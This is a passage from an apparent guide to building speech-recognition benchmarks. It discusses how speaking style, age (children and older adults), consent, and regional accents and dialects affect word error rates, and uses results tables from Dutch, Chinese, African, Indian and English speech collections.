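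An archive also limits what the benchmark can represent. People who were old in 1968 learned to speak around 1900, and their tapes reflect the equipment of the time. Good results on these tapes matter to a library transcribing its collections, but the 2016 interviews are the better choice for a benchmark of today's speakers. In any sociolinguistic interview, one person tells long stories to an attentive listener, so results on interviews are weak evidence of how well a model handles commands to a phone or a quick exchange between friends.

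### How much style changes the error rate

The most useful evidence comes from running the same systems on several styles. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 systems on African-accented English and listed results on general English test sets for many of them. The table gives the WER (%) of three systems. The first four test sets are general, and the last four contain African accents.

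| Test set | Speech | Parakeet v2 | Whisper large-v3 | Canary-Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | Audiobooks | 1.69 | 2.01 | 1.61 |
| TED-LIUM | Talks | 3.38 | 3.86 | 1.90 |
| VoxPopuli | European Parliament | 5.95 | 9.54 | 5.66 |
| AMI | Meetings | 11.16 | 15.95 | 10.19 |
| AfriSpeech-200 | Read sentences | 30.20 | 26.49 | 29.87 |
| AfriSpeech-Parliamentary | Parliamentary debates | 18.45 | 19.99 | 18.18 |
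| AfriSpeech-Dialog | Conversations | 11.23 | 13.49 | 96.64 |
| Afro-Call-Centers | Real customer calls | 20.96 | 24.69 | 39.09 |

For all three systems, error rates on the general sets rise steadily from audiobooks to meetings. On the African sets, however, Parakeet's WER is almost three times as high on read sentences as on conversations, and 12 of the 19 systems did better on the conversations. Ashungafac and colleagues' own figures therefore only partly support their conclusion that conversation is harder than reading.

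One likely reason is vocabulary. The read sentences include clinical texts, which are full of terms that rarely come up in conversation. On another collection in the same benchmark, all of it read speech, Parakeet's WER is 22.6% for numbers and 65.6% for African names. Filling the "read" part of a benchmark with names would therefore make reading look like the hardest style.

Canary-Qwen's WER of 96.64% on conversations probably has little to do with style either. Ashungafac and colleagues gave the systems each recording uncut, and the conversations last about eight minutes on average. On the calls in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, which a program or a person had first cut into shorter pieces, the same system's WER was between 8.6% and 10.0%. How the audio is cut can matter as much as the speech. Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 10.7% on those calls when people chose the cuts, and 42.9% when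 a program cut the audio every 30 seconds.

Those calls allow a more even comparison of accents within one style. They contain 128.6 hours of unscripted conversation in which 156 speakers, with 14 accents between them, play customers and agents. Averaged over 12 systems, the WER ranged from 6.2% for Australian to 14.8% for Singaporean English, so the choice of speakers can more than double the error rate on conversational speech.

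For the Indian benchmark, Bhogale and colleagues recorded people reading sentences, answering prompts without preparation and talking in pairs, all within one collection effort. Style had the largest effect of all the factors they examined, including age, gender and education. Averaged over the 22 languages, Google's Gemini 3 Pro made errors in about 22% of words in read speech and nearly 39% in conversation. The other systems also did much worse on conversation. The scoring counted several spellings of a word as correct, so rigid spelling rules do not explain the gap.

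Some of the 17-point gap may come from the phone line rather than from conversational speech. Bhogale and colleagues collected the conversations over a phone channel that samples sound 8,000 times a second, so the recordings contain nothing above 4,000 hertz, where much of the difference between "s" and "f" lies.

### Separating style from everything else

The effects of speaking style are easily confused with those of microphone, topic and speaker, because these tend to change with the style. *Personalized Korean Lipreading as Visual Speech Recognition* (2026) shows how much this can distort a comparison. The paper is about recognising speech from silent video of the mouth, but the method applies equally to audio.

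The lowest character error rate, 4.8%, was for ordinary people reading sentences that had also appeared in the system's training text. The highest, 35.0%, was for professional speakers talking spontaneously. It would be easy to attribute the whole 30-point gap to style. The groups in between break it into three steps:

| Speakers and speech | Character error rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
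| Ordinary people reading familiar sentences | 4.8% | – |
| Ordinary people reading new sentences | 11.8% | +7.0 points (wording) |
| Professionals reading new sentences | 22.3% | +10.5 points (speakers) |
| Professionals talking spontaneously | 35.0% | +12.7 points (style) |

Style accounts for less than half of the total. The collection also contains no spontaneous speech by ordinary people, which is what the system is meant to handle. Adding up the other differences can't make up for this missing speech, because style may affect ordinary people more or less than professionals.

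The Dutch recordings of Feng and colleagues, in which the same speakers read aloud and talked to a machine, suggest that such differences are real. Average WER was 13.7 points higher for talking to the machine than for reading among native speakers, but only 5.5 points higher among non-native speakers, whose read speech was already hard for the system. The increase was 17 points for native teenagers and 8 for native children. A builder who records teenagers in both styles but children in only one cannot work out the children's missing score from the teenagers' results, which is a good reason to cross styles with age bands in the grid.

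Sociolinguists have long recorded people both talking and reading aloud. Labov talked with each New Yorker for half an hour to an hour, then asked them to read two short texts in colloquial language. Fieldworkers also collected reading passages in CORAAL's 2016 interviews, which Kendall and Farrington cut from the published interviews and planned to release separately. Each session of the Nepali-accented English dataset combines read prompts with one free answer about a hobby or other interest. The Dutch IFA Spoken Language corpus has about 41 minutes of speech from each of eight people in a variety of styles, which is enough to study those eight in detail but not to compare regions or ages.

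Read and conversational recordings usually contain different words, even when the speaker and microphone are the same. In a stricter design, speakers return to read a transcript of their own conversation. The words and the voice then stay the same, so most of the difference in error rate comes from speaking style.

In the invented national benchmark, each cell has different speakers, so a gap between the read and conversational scores could partly reflect differences between those speakers. The builders could record a few dozen extra people in both styles, with the same equipment, and report that comparison separately from the main score.

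### Recordings that fit more than one style

A scripted podcast is both read speech and a broadcast, so a single label can't record both its preparation and its situation. Srivastav and colleagues label GigaSpeech, which mixes audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos, as both "read" and "spontaneous". It is better to assign the podcast to the broadcast domain, where someone captioning podcasts would look for it, and to note separately that the speaker used a script. The benchmark's builder can then check whether most of the broadcast recordings are scripted, in which case the domain tests little besides read speech.

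Speaking style varies within a single parliamentary recording. A member delivering a prepared statement sounds much like a lecturer, while the shouted exchange that follows is closer to a meeting. The African parliamentary recordings contain noise and overlapping voices. Ashungafac and colleagues use them to represent the legal domain but acknowledge that the recordings lack courtroom language. Company earnings calls also begin with prepared statements and then move to questions. In both cases, the benchmark builder can split the recording where the style changes and score the parts separately.

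Role-played calls have natural wording in an artificial situation. For *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, pairs of speakers chose a topic, agreed on a rough scenario and then talked without a script. They made up names and account numbers, and the organisers discouraged heavy swearing. Some speakers may not have known the technical terms a real agent would use. None of them had really lost money or waited an hour on hold, which could matter because Harrington and colleagues list emotional speech among the things that make recognition harder.

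The great advantage of role-played calls is that the builder can publish them. Real calls contain private information, and the set of real calls in *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* remains unreleased. Parakeet's WER was 21.0% on those calls and 9.6% on the role-played ones, but the real set has only 48 minutes of speech, from two African countries, so the difference could come from accent or from the phone line. Role-played calls belong in the conversation domain with their own label. A company with access to real calls can check privately whether systems rank the same way on both kinds.

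### A national example: the Spoken Dutch Corpus

The Spoken Dutch Corpus, which the Netherlands and Flanders built around 2000, comes close to covering all five styles. Its planners started from the situation in which people speak. The corpus's *Design and motivation* explains that they distinguished dialogue from monologue, private from public speech, broadcast from non-broadcast, and scripted from unscripted, so a podcast can be public, broadcast and scripted at the same time.

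The finished corpus has 15 components and 8.9 million words, by the Spoken Dutch Corpus project's own count. Grouped by the five styles, they look like this:

| Style | Components | Words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Texts read aloud | 903,000 | 10% |
| Broadcast | News, reports, commentaries, interviews and debates | 1,698,000 | 19% |
| Lecture | School lessons, lectures and seminars, speeches and sermons | 564,000 | 6% |
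| Conversation | Face-to-face and telephone conversations, meetings, simulated negotiations | 5,185,000 | 58% |
| Interview | Interviews with teachers of Dutch | 565,000 | 6% |

Conversation makes up by far the largest share of the Spoken Dutch Corpus, unlike in most collections for speech recognition. Volunteers recorded many of the conversations in their own homes. The planners wanted three million words each of face-to-face and telephone conversation but obtained 2.6 million and 2.1 million, the largest shortfall in words of any style. The project had a fixed budget of 4.6 million euros, including transcription, and needed the consent of every speaker.

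Scores vary widely between styles. Feng and colleagues' system, trained on the Dutch part of the corpus, had a WER of 5.5% on the corpus's broadcast news and 20.8% on its telephone conversations. Conversation would dominate an average over all the corpus's words, while an average that weighted five styles equally would give lectures as much influence as conversation, even though lectures have about a ninth as many words.

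The interviews match the five styles least well. All the interviewees are teachers of Dutch, whose job requires a good command of the standard language, and the whole corpus aims to represent standard Dutch. A benchmark builder who wants interviews with farmers, factory workers or speakers of a strong dialect would have to use dialect researchers' archives.

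## Including children and older adults

Most speech recognition systems are trained mainly on speech from working-age adults. Feng and colleagues, for example, trained their Dutch system on speech from people aged 18 to 65. Children and older people differ from these speakers in how they sound and use language, so a benchmark that leaves them out can overstate how well a system serves the public.

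### How speech changes over a lifetime

Children have short vocal folds, which make their voices high. Their vocal tract (the throat, mouth and nose) is also short, which raises its resonances. Listeners tell vowels apart by these resonances, so a child's "ah" differs physically from an adult's even when the child pronounces it correctly. During puberty, boys' voices drop by about an octave within a few years.

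Young children are also still learning to control their tongue and lips, and may pronounce the same word differently from one minute to the next. *Speech Recognition for Early Learning*, a project page from DrivenData, a company that runs data-science competitions, lists typical patterns such as "tup" for "cup", "nana" for "banana" and "ephelant" for "elephant". Children's grammar differs too, so a system that learned likely word sequences from adults will give a low probability to "she goed home".

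The vocal folds lose muscle and flexibility in old age, and the voice often becomes quieter, hoarser or shakier. Older people tend to speak more slowly. They usually keep a large vocabulary but take longer to find a name or word, which adds pauses. The age at which these changes begin varies widely.

Mispronounced sounds explain only part of the recognition errors for children and older adults. In *Towards inclusive automatic speech recognition*, Feng, Halpern and colleagues (2023) checked which Dutch speech sounds two systems got wrong most often and found largely the same ones in every age group. They suggest that pitch, speaking rate and choice of words also matter.

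### Setting the age bands

Age bands should be narrow where speech changes quickly and wide where it changes slowly. A benchmark for the whole population could use these eight:

| Age band | Reason for a separate band |
|---|---|
| 3–4 | Many sounds still developing; cannot read |
| 5–7 | Clearer pronunciation; learning to read |
| 8–11 | Can read prompts; voice still high |
| 12–17 | Pronunciation close to adult; voices break |
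| 18–64 | Little change in the voice |
| 65–74 | Changes often mild |
| 75–84 | Changes more common and more marked |
| 85 and over | High error rates likely; speakers hard to recruit |

A single age band for children would hide large differences in error rates. The Learning Agency's *Closing the Child Speech Recognition Gap* summarises two earlier studies that found word error rates of about 35% at ages 4 to 6, about 20% at ages 6 to 10, and 11 to 13% at ages 10 to 13. One of the studies also found that children's speech becomes much less variable after about age 12, which is a good reason to start a new band there.

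Even the wide band for adults may hide differences that exact ages would show. An Arabic study that Feng, Halpern and colleagues cite found better recognition for speakers under 30 than for those over 30.

Researchers disagree about where old age begins. In *SeniorTalk*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise two Mandarin collections of "elderly" speech for accepting speakers from the age of 55. Their own 202 speakers are all between 75 and 85. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for another boundary at 85 in *WildElder*, a set of Mandarin recordings from online videos. Their best system had a character error rate of between 12.8% and 16.2% in the three five-year bands from 70 to 85, then 20.1% at 85 to 90 and 24.4% at 90 to 95.

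The figure for the oldest age band comes from only 30 sentences. Annotators also estimated ages from how speakers looked and sounded, so they may have placed speakers with unclear voices in too old a band. That alone would make error rates appear to rise with age.

Computers are not much better at guessing ages. In *Age-Aware Adapter Tuning for Children's Speech Recognition*, Li (2026) trained a program to sort children's recordings into four age groups, and it was right 74% of the time. Builders should ask speakers or their parents for their ages instead.

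Crossing all eight age bands with every style and region would be too expensive for most projects. The invented national benchmark has only three bands, but its builders can set quotas for narrower bands inside the existing cells. Its 12 cells for children contain 240 speakers. The four read cells could each have ten children aged 8 to 11 and ten aged 12 to 17, and the eight conversation and interview cells could each have five children from each of the four narrower bands. That gives 40 children in each of the two youngest bands and 80 in each of the other two. The builders could then report a rate for each band nationally, but not for each band within a region.

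### Benchmarks of children's speech

In mid-2025, DrivenData tested two systems on four collections of American children's speech. One was the medium-sized version of Whisper, and the other was KidWhisper, a version of it with further training on children's speech. *Benchmarking speech recognition for kids* (Wetstone, 2026) reported the results in October 2026.

| Collection | Children | Age or school year | Situation |
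|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis Weismer | 131 | 2.5–5.5 years | Talking with an adult in a laboratory |
| Cameron | 40 | 3–5 years | Telling a story |
| JIBO Kids | 110 | Pre-kindergarten to grade 1 | Naming letters and digits, and talking with a robot |
| My Science Tutor | 1,371 | Grades 3–5 | Discussing science with a virtual tutor |

The word error rate (WER) was 13 to 17% for children in grades 3 to 5 (about 8 to 11 years old) and 70 to 76% for toddlers and preschoolers. Leading systems at the time had WERs of 6 to 7% on adult benchmarks.

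These groups of children differ in more than age. All the older ones come from My Science Tutor, which was also part of KidWhisper's training data, and many of the youngest were talking freely with an adult. The Ellis Weismer collection includes children who started talking late. None of the four collections covers grade 2. The performance gap between the groups is so large that age very probably accounts for much of it, but nobody can calculate how much from these figures.

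The Cameron collection also labels each child's dialect. Whisper's WER was 73% for children who spoke African American English and 55% for the others. KidWhisper's extra training on children's speech lowered these rates to 66% and 49%, leaving the gap almost unchanged. Only 20 children in the collection spoke African American English, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

DrivenData then ran a competition to build better systems and retrained the winning approaches on more data. The table compares the resulting word model with Parakeet v2, which Li tested on recordings from the same competition before training it on children's speech. The two test sets contain different selections of recordings, so the difference between the columns only roughly measures progress.

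| Age | Parakeet v2, WER | DrivenData's word model, WER |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 58.2% | 31% |
| 5–7 | 34.2% | 11% |
| 8–11 | 14.7% | 10% |
| 12 and over | 41.1% | 5% |

Teenagers were nearly three times as hard to recognise as 8- to 11-year-olds for one system but the easiest group for another. The recordings explain the difference. According to Li, the oldest group only says single words in pronunciation tests, which give a system no context, while children aged 8 to 11 mostly read longer passages. After Li trained an add-on for Parakeet on children's recordings, including some of single words, Parakeet's WER for the oldest group fell from 41.1% to 4.9%. DrivenData's 5% is therefore weak evidence of how well its model would transcribe a teenager's conversation.

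The choice of recordings matters for other models from the competition too. ZFTurbo reports in *Qwen3 ASR Children Words* that one of them had a WER of 10% on its developer's validation set but 20% on the competition's private test set.

### Comparing children with older adults

*GigaSpeechBench* has about ten hours of speech from each age group in each of two languages. These are the lowest error rates that Tu and colleagues found:

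| Language and measure | Children | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| English (WER) | 17.91% | 13.54% |
| Chinese (CER) | 9.30% | 9.13% |

In English, 13 of the 14 systems made more errors on children's speech than on older adults' speech. In Chinese, the five most accurate systems had nearly equal error rates for the two groups, and three of them did slightly better on children's speech.

Tu and colleagues conclude that systems still struggle with children and older adults. But their benchmark has no matching recordings of other adults, and they give no age limits for either group, so the figures do not isolate the effect of age. The nearest comparison is with the benchmark's recordings on specialist subjects. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the best system on older English speakers, had WERs of 5.0 to 9.1% on the twelve English subjects, compared with 18.3% for children and 13.5% for older adults. However,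 someone explaining finance or medicine in a video may also speak more carefully than a child at play or a grandparent telling a family story.

### Do systems do worse on older adults?

Results for older adults are less consistent than those for young children, partly because studies compare them with different people. The Dutch recordings that Feng and colleagues used come from JASMIN, an extension of the Spoken Dutch Corpus that adds children, teenagers, people over 65 and non-native speakers. It remains in use: Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026) evaluated nine recent models on its children's speech and on a second Dutch collection. These are the average WERs that Feng and colleagues found for native speakers from the Netherlands in 2021:

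| Age | Reading aloud | Talking to a machine |
|---|---|---|
| 7–11 | 35.3% | 43.4% |
| 12–16 | 18.4% | 35.3% |
| 65 and over | 24.2% | 39.5% |

The 2023 study, which used different systems, also found significantly more errors for older adults than for teenagers. But JASMIN has no native speakers between 17 and 64, so neither study can show whether the systems make more errors for older adults than for middle-aged ones. Comparing JASMIN's older speakers with the adults in the original Spoken Dutch Corpus would not settle this, because the recording conditions differ.

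The gap between older adults and teenagers also depends heavily on region. On read speech, the WERs were:

| Region | Teenagers | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| West | 19.3% | 20.8% |
| Transitional | 22.9% | 23.7% |
| North | 16.8% | 17.0% |
| South | 17.9% | 35.7% |
| Flanders | 40.5% | 29.9% |

In three of the four Dutch regions, older adults did almost as well as teenagers. In the South their error rate was twice as high, and in Flanders it was more than 10 points lower. Leaving out the South and weighting the other Dutch regions by their number of speakers shrinks the gap on read speech from 5.8 points to about 2. Feng and colleagues link the high rate in the South to the Dutch "g" sound, which southerners pronounce more softly. Whether a researcher found a serious problem with older speakers or none would therefore have depended on whether they recorded only southerners or only northerners.

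Region does not explain all the differences in error rates. When people talked to a machine, older adults in the West and the Transitional region also had error rates 4 to 5 percentage points higher than teenagers there. Error rates varied widely among older speakers too. Some had a WER above 50% even when reading aloud, and Feng and colleagues suggest that these people articulated less clearly because they were over 75.

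Error rates depend on the system tested as much as on the speakers. On *SeniorTalk*, Whisper's largest version had a character error rate of 57.7%, while Paraformer, trained on 60,000 hours of Chinese speech, had a rate of 14.9%. Testing only Whisper would suggest that speech recognition barely works on conversation among people over 75. Chen and colleagues did not record younger people for comparison, so even Paraformer's rate cannot show how much harder older voices are to recognize.

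The speakers in this collection are labelled by strength of accent. In the paper's experiments, the most accurate system trained from scratch on the collection had a character error rate of 20.7% for speech without an accent, 33.0% for light accents, 35.3% for moderate ones and 64.3% for heavy ones. All these speakers belong to the same ten-year age range, so an age comparison that ignores accent could easily be misleading.

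Gender can also distort the comparison. In *WildElder*, the CER was 16.9% for men and 10.4% for women. Women live longer and were easier to recruit for *SeniorTalk*, where they outnumber men by almost two to one. If the share of women rises from one age band to the next, the increase can hide some of the effect of age.

To test whether a system does worse on older adults, benchmark builders need to compare them with middle-aged speakers from the same regions, with a similar balance of men and women, doing the same task on the same equipment. Few collections come close to meeting these conditions. Chen and colleagues list one that does, elderLUCID, which has 83 English speakers aged 19 to 84, but it contains read speech. For children, The Learning Agency's *Finetuning ASR Models for Child Voices* calls for a matched dataset to measure the performance gap between children and adults.

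### Getting children to talk

Children under about six can't read prompts, so researchers can instead record them naming pictures, retelling a story from a picture book or playing with a parent. For *The JIBO Kids Corpus*, Shankar, Afshan and colleagues (2024) recorded children interacting with a robot in a classroom.

Each method gives a different kind of speech. Picture naming lets researchers choose the words and makes the reference transcript easy to write, but produces only isolated words. Storytelling produces whole sentences, though shy children may say very little. Children can also repeat sentences after an adult, but they may copy the adult's pronunciation and rhythm. Play gives the most natural speech but also the most overlapping voices, so someone has to separate the child's words from the adult's.

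Tests of reading aloud can be misleading even for children who have learned to read. In JASMIN, the gap in error rate between children and teenagers was 17 points for reading aloud and 8 for talking to a machine. After listening to a few recordings, Feng, Halpern and colleagues suspected that the children's hesitations and loud voices while reading had raised their error rates. A test of reading aloud therefore measures how well a system handles hesitant reading as well as young voices. That is useful for a reading tutor, but a voice assistant should be tested on spontaneous requests.

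A benchmark should use at least one task that every age group can do, so that builders can compare the groups on the same task. For example, preschoolers, schoolchildren and adults could all describe the same wordless picture story.

### Consent and access

A parent or guardian normally has to agree before a researcher records a child. In the United States, for example, online services aimed at children generally need a parent's verifiable consent before collecting voice recordings from children under 13. Researchers should also ask for the child's agreement, in words the child understands, and stop if the child no longer wants to take part. The consent form should explain who will hear the recordings, whether companies may use them and how the family can withdraw them.

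Parents can supply information that a young child can't, such as the languages spoken at home and any hearing or speech problems. But requiring parental consent can skew the sample, because families who distrust researchers or can't read the language of the consent form are less likely to return it. Translating the form and having a familiar teacher answer questions may help.

Chen and colleagues recorded pairs of older people in care facilities and offered them several topics, in case they had trouble with memory or concentration. They obtained spoken and written consent, checked ages against identity documents and paid each person 330 to 400 yuan, depending on local living costs. Recording in care facilities made recruitment easier, but residents may be frailer than other people their age.

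Criminals can also use voice recordings to imitate people and commit fraud. Chen and colleagues therefore give access only to approved academic researchers and forbid commercial use. Such rules protect the speakers but prevent companies from testing their products on the data. Researchers must apply for access to the children's recordings in TalkBank's *Child Speech Challenge*. DrivenData kept the most sensitive audio from competitors and used it only to retrain the final models.

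### Separating age from illness

Many illnesses that affect speech become more common with age. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) describes people with cognitive impairment as speaking more slowly, quietly and hoarsely than healthy people, with more pauses. Healthy ageing can cause similar changes, so nobody can reliably tell it from cognitive impairment by listening. The paper also reports that Whisper was less accurate for older adults with dementia. If a benchmark's oldest age band includes more people with dementia than the band below it, some of the difference in accuracy between the bands will come from the disease.

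Excluding everyone who is ill would make the comparison cleaner but the benchmark less representative, because patients are among the main users of some products. In *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?*, Van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues (2025) tested systems on older Dutch adults talking to a chatbot for geriatric care. A test set of healthy volunteers would be a poor guide to how such a chatbot performs.

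Benchmark builders can instead include people with common conditions and children with delayed speech, and use the recorded diagnoses to report each age band's error rate with and without these speakers. Recording region, first language and gender also helps avoid misleading age results such as the one in Fair-speech.

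## Including regional accents and dialects

Regional accents differ in pronunciation, while dialects also differ in words and grammar. *RegSpeech12* (Hassan, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 100 hours of recorded speech from 12 regions of Bangladesh and lists one sentence, about shopping for Eid, in each region's form. In Barishal, the standard Bengali *korte hobe* ("have to do") becomes *korte oibe*, which is mostly a difference in pronunciation. In Noakhali it becomes *koron laigbo*, and *bajar hodai* replaces *kenakata*, the standard word for shopping. A system trained only on standard Bengali would therefore have to handle unfamiliar words in Noakhali as well as the unfamiliar sounds of Barishal.

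### Deciding who speaks which variety

To compare varieties, a benchmark's builders must assign each speaker to one. Location is the easiest thing to ask about, and asking where someone lived as a child and teenager is better than asking for their birthplace or current residence. Birthplace is misleading for people who moved as small children, and people who move as adults often keep much of the accent they grew up with. Two people from the same street may still speak differently because of their class, ethnic group or parents' origins.

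Speakers can also describe their own accent, but their terms vary widely. In 2023, Sanabria, Bogoychev and colleagues released *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (EdAcc), which contains almost 40 hours of video calls between friends. They asked the speakers about their accent, their first and second languages, and everywhere they had lived for more than three years. One speaker described their accent as "Scottish (Fife)" and another as "fluent". A linguist shortened the first answer to "Scottish English" and replaced answers like the second with a label based on the speaker's history.

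Sanabria and colleagues stress that these labels are not definitive, because accents are partly a matter of identity and many speakers had lived in several places. They published the original answers, so other researchers can group the speakers differently.

An expert who listens to the recordings can apply the same standard to every speaker. However, this takes time, and a specialist in Scottish English may not be able to tell Nigerian from Ghanaian English. Experts also have only the recording to judge from, and a speaker who reads carefully may give them few clues.

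Benchmark builders who use online videos usually can't question the speakers. For *GigaSpeechBench*, Tu and colleagues checked channel descriptions, video titles, comments and uploader details, and kept a channel only if these consistently pointed to the same variety. This method misses a Scot whose cooking channel never mentions Scotland, for example. It may also favour people who exaggerate their accent for an audience.

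### Measuring dialect density

All these methods put a speaker in one group, although people use a dialect to different degrees. Dialect density measures the degree. Researchers count the dialect features in a stretch of speech and divide by the number of words. Johnson, Everson and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Dialect Density Estimation for African American English*, calculate it separately for pronunciation and grammar, and then for both together:

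Dialect density = (pronunciation features + grammar features) / words

The sentence "they walking to the wes' side" has one pronunciation feature, the missing "t" in "west", and one grammar feature, the missing "are". That makes two dialect features in six words, so its dialect density is 2/6, or 33%.

African American English has its own rules and varies by region. The table gives average densities for speakers from four of the places in CORAAL, a collection of sociolinguistic interviews. The parts do not always add up because of rounding.

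| Place | Pronunciation | Grammar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | 16.6% | 2.8% | 19.4% |
| Washington, DC | 8.3% | 0.4% | 8.8% |
| Rochester, New York | 4.1% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| Lower East Side, New York City | 1.8% | 2.5% | 4.2% |

Rochester and the Lower East Side have nearly the same feature total, but most of the features are pronunciation in Rochester and grammar on the Lower East Side. The two kinds of feature cause different errors. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, ran five systems on 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers in CORAAL. They compared a pronunciation feature, shortened consonant clusters (as in "tes'" for "test"), with a grammar feature, the null copula, which is the omission of "is" or "are" (as in "she happy").

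The null copula raised the word error rate (WER) of the whole utterance more than a shortened consonant cluster did. A shortened cluster mostly caused errors in the word that contained it, and raised the utterance's WER significantly in only one of the five systems. When both features occurred together, their effects added up, although Mojarad and Tang could not rule out a moderate interaction. Larger or better-trained versions of a system made fewer errors overall, but the effect of each feature did not consistently shrink. Benchmark builders who use dialect density should therefore report pronunciation and grammar separately.

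Trained raters can also give the same speech quite different dialect density scores, though they tend to agree on which speakers use more dialect features. Speakers use more dialect with some listeners than with others, so a score describes a recording better than a person. For a benchmark this is partly an advantage, because researchers can compare a recording's density with a model's error rate on it without assigning the speaker to a dialect group.

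Counting dialect features by hand is slow, so Johnson and colleagues trained a program to estimate dialect density from short recordings. Over 200 random splits of the data, its estimates correlated with human scores at 0.68 on average for total density, but only 0.39 for grammar. The lower correlation for grammar may be partly due to missing words. *Learning to Recognize Dialect Features* (2020) reports that, in tests on Indian English, omissions such as a dropped preposition were among the hardest features to detect automatically.

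The program also relies on a speech recogniser's transcripts and on how unlikely their wording would be in mainstream American English. A speaker may therefore get a high density score only because the recogniser mistranscribed their speech, so using these scores to explain recognition errors would be partly circular.

### Letting a classifier choose the label

A classifier can label the accent or dialect in a recording when the speaker can't be asked. In *Voxlect*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) combined 30 public datasets, totalling more than two million recordings, and trained classifiers for varieties of English, Arabic, Spanish, Mandarin and other languages. The best English classifier labelled 83% of recordings correctly. The best German one scored 0.906 out of 1 on macro-F1, a measure that penalises both missed and wrong labels and counts every variety equally.

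Most of the classifiers' mistakes involve neighbouring varieties. In Mandarin, the most frequent confusion was between Zhongyuan and Ji-Lu, two adjacent northern dialects, at 21.3%. Feng, Huang and colleagues also warn that many training labels are self-reported, so the classifiers inherit the inconsistencies in those reports. The researchers have not yet tested whether a classifier trained on read speech works on natural speech.

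Wrong labels can make the gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose two equally large groups have true WERs of 10% and 20%, and a classifier assigns a random 17% of each group to the other. The measured WERs would be 11.7% and 18.3%, a gap of 6.6 points instead of 10.

A classifier's mistakes are probably not random, because a faint accent is harder to classify than a strong one. To compare error rates, Feng, Huang and colleagues used only recordings for which the classifier gave its label a probability above 0.7. That removes many doubtful labels, but it may also remove speakers with mild accents and so exaggerate the differences between groups. In their tests on Mandarin and German, predicted and original labels led to the same broad conclusions. For example, Southwestern Mandarin had the highest WER of the regional Mandarin dialects with both sets of labels. Classifiers are therefore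 useful for finding possible problems in large unlabelled collections, but a benchmark's main labels should come from the speakers where possible.

### Results for six English accents

Tu and colleagues collected ten hours of online video for each of six English accents and tested 15 systems. The table gives the lowest WER (%) that any system achieved, followed by the results of three of the systems.

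| Accent | Lowest | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Whisper large-v3 | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian | 7.04 | 7.04 | 7.91 | 33.00 |
| Filipino | 10.81 | 10.81 | 13.68 | 12.95 |
| Singaporean | 12.44 | 12.44 | 14.02 | 14.34 |
| Chinese | 12.98 | 14.62 | 17.28 | 17.35 |
| Japanese | 15.25 | 21.52 | 17.55 | 21.48 |
| Scottish | 23.68 | 24.29 | 27.24 | 28.22 |

Scottish English was the hardest accent for 12 of the 15 systems, although most Scots are native speakers of English. A benchmark that divided people only into native and non-native speakers would miss this. The set can't show how many of the errors come from the accent itself, because each accent comes from different videos, with different topics and background noise, and there are no matching recordings of American or southern English speakers.

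Systems also rank differently on different accents. Microsoft's Azure had the fifth-lowest WER on Filipino English but the highest on Indian English, at 33.00%. Twelve of the other 14 systems had WERs between 7% and 12% on Indian English. GPT-4o Transcribe had a WER of 66.12% on Chinese-accented English and 17.12% on Indian English. A company with customers in India could make a poor choice if it relied on an average over all six accents.

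Results this far from the others are worth checking before anyone attributes them to the model. Some commercial services have separate models for particular accents, as did the one Sanabria and colleagues tested, so an unsuitable setting could raise the error rate. A system might also mistake heavily accented English for another language and transcribe it in that language. Reading a few dozen transcripts would usually reveal such a problem.

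### How finely to divide

The same results show that a label such as "Asian English" can hide large differences between accents. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had an average WER of 13.3% over the five Asian accents, but its WER was 7.0% for Indian English and 21.5% for Japanese-accented English.

*Voxlect* divides Asian English into South, Southeast and East Asian varieties. For Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the Southeast Asian label would hide little variation, because the system's results on Filipino and Singaporean English differ by less than two points. The East Asian label would combine Chinese- and Japanese-accented English, on which its results differ by seven points. Whether a division is fine enough therefore depends partly on the system, so benchmark builders can't know this for future systems.

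The label "Indian English" is also broad. It covers first-language speakers of Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and many other languages, as well as people who grew up speaking English. Indian English was the easiest of the six accents in *GigaSpeechBench*, but Sanabria and colleagues found that all their systems did worse on Indian, Jamaican and Nigerian English than on other native varieties. The results may differ because systems have improved since 2023 and because online videos differ from calls between friends. The two collections may also contain different kinds of Indian speakers, but researchers can't check this when all the speakers share a single label.

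Very narrow labels have the opposite problem of leaving few speakers in each group. Hassan and colleagues recorded people from 99 subregions but grouped them into 12 regions. Speech in two of these regions, Narsingdi and Kishoreganj, is close to standard Bengali in words and grammar, while the dialects of Chittagong and Rangpur are much further from it. If money is short, a benchmark builder could merge the first two and keep the others separate.

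Benchmark designers also need to say why they chose their regions. Hassan and colleagues looked for districts far apart, since people who live close together tend to speak alike, but they also favoured districts where they had acquaintances who could help. This is a practical way to start a collection, but it is unclear how well the 12 regions represent the country.

A sensible compromise is to report results for a few broad varieties, each with enough speakers, and to collect more detail about each speaker's background. If later results differ sharply within a variety, researchers can divide its speakers by first language or where they grew up without making new recordings.

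### Results for dialects

Dialects can produce much higher error rates than accents. *GigaSpeechBench* covers six Chinese dialects, which many linguists regard as separate languages because their speakers often can't understand one another. The table gives character error rates (%).

| Dialect | Main area | Lowest | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yue (Cantonese) | Guangdong, Hong Kong | 6.13 | 7.13 | 39.75 |
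| Wu | Shanghai and surroundings | 16.96 | 24.20 | 73.32 |
| Xiang | Hunan | 19.92 | 25.01 | 60.58 |
| Jin | Shanxi | 22.83 | 27.62 | 53.78 |
| Min | Fujian, Taiwan | 27.72 | 56.98 | 69.14 |
| Gan | Jiangxi | 43.20 | 49.48 | 66.13 |

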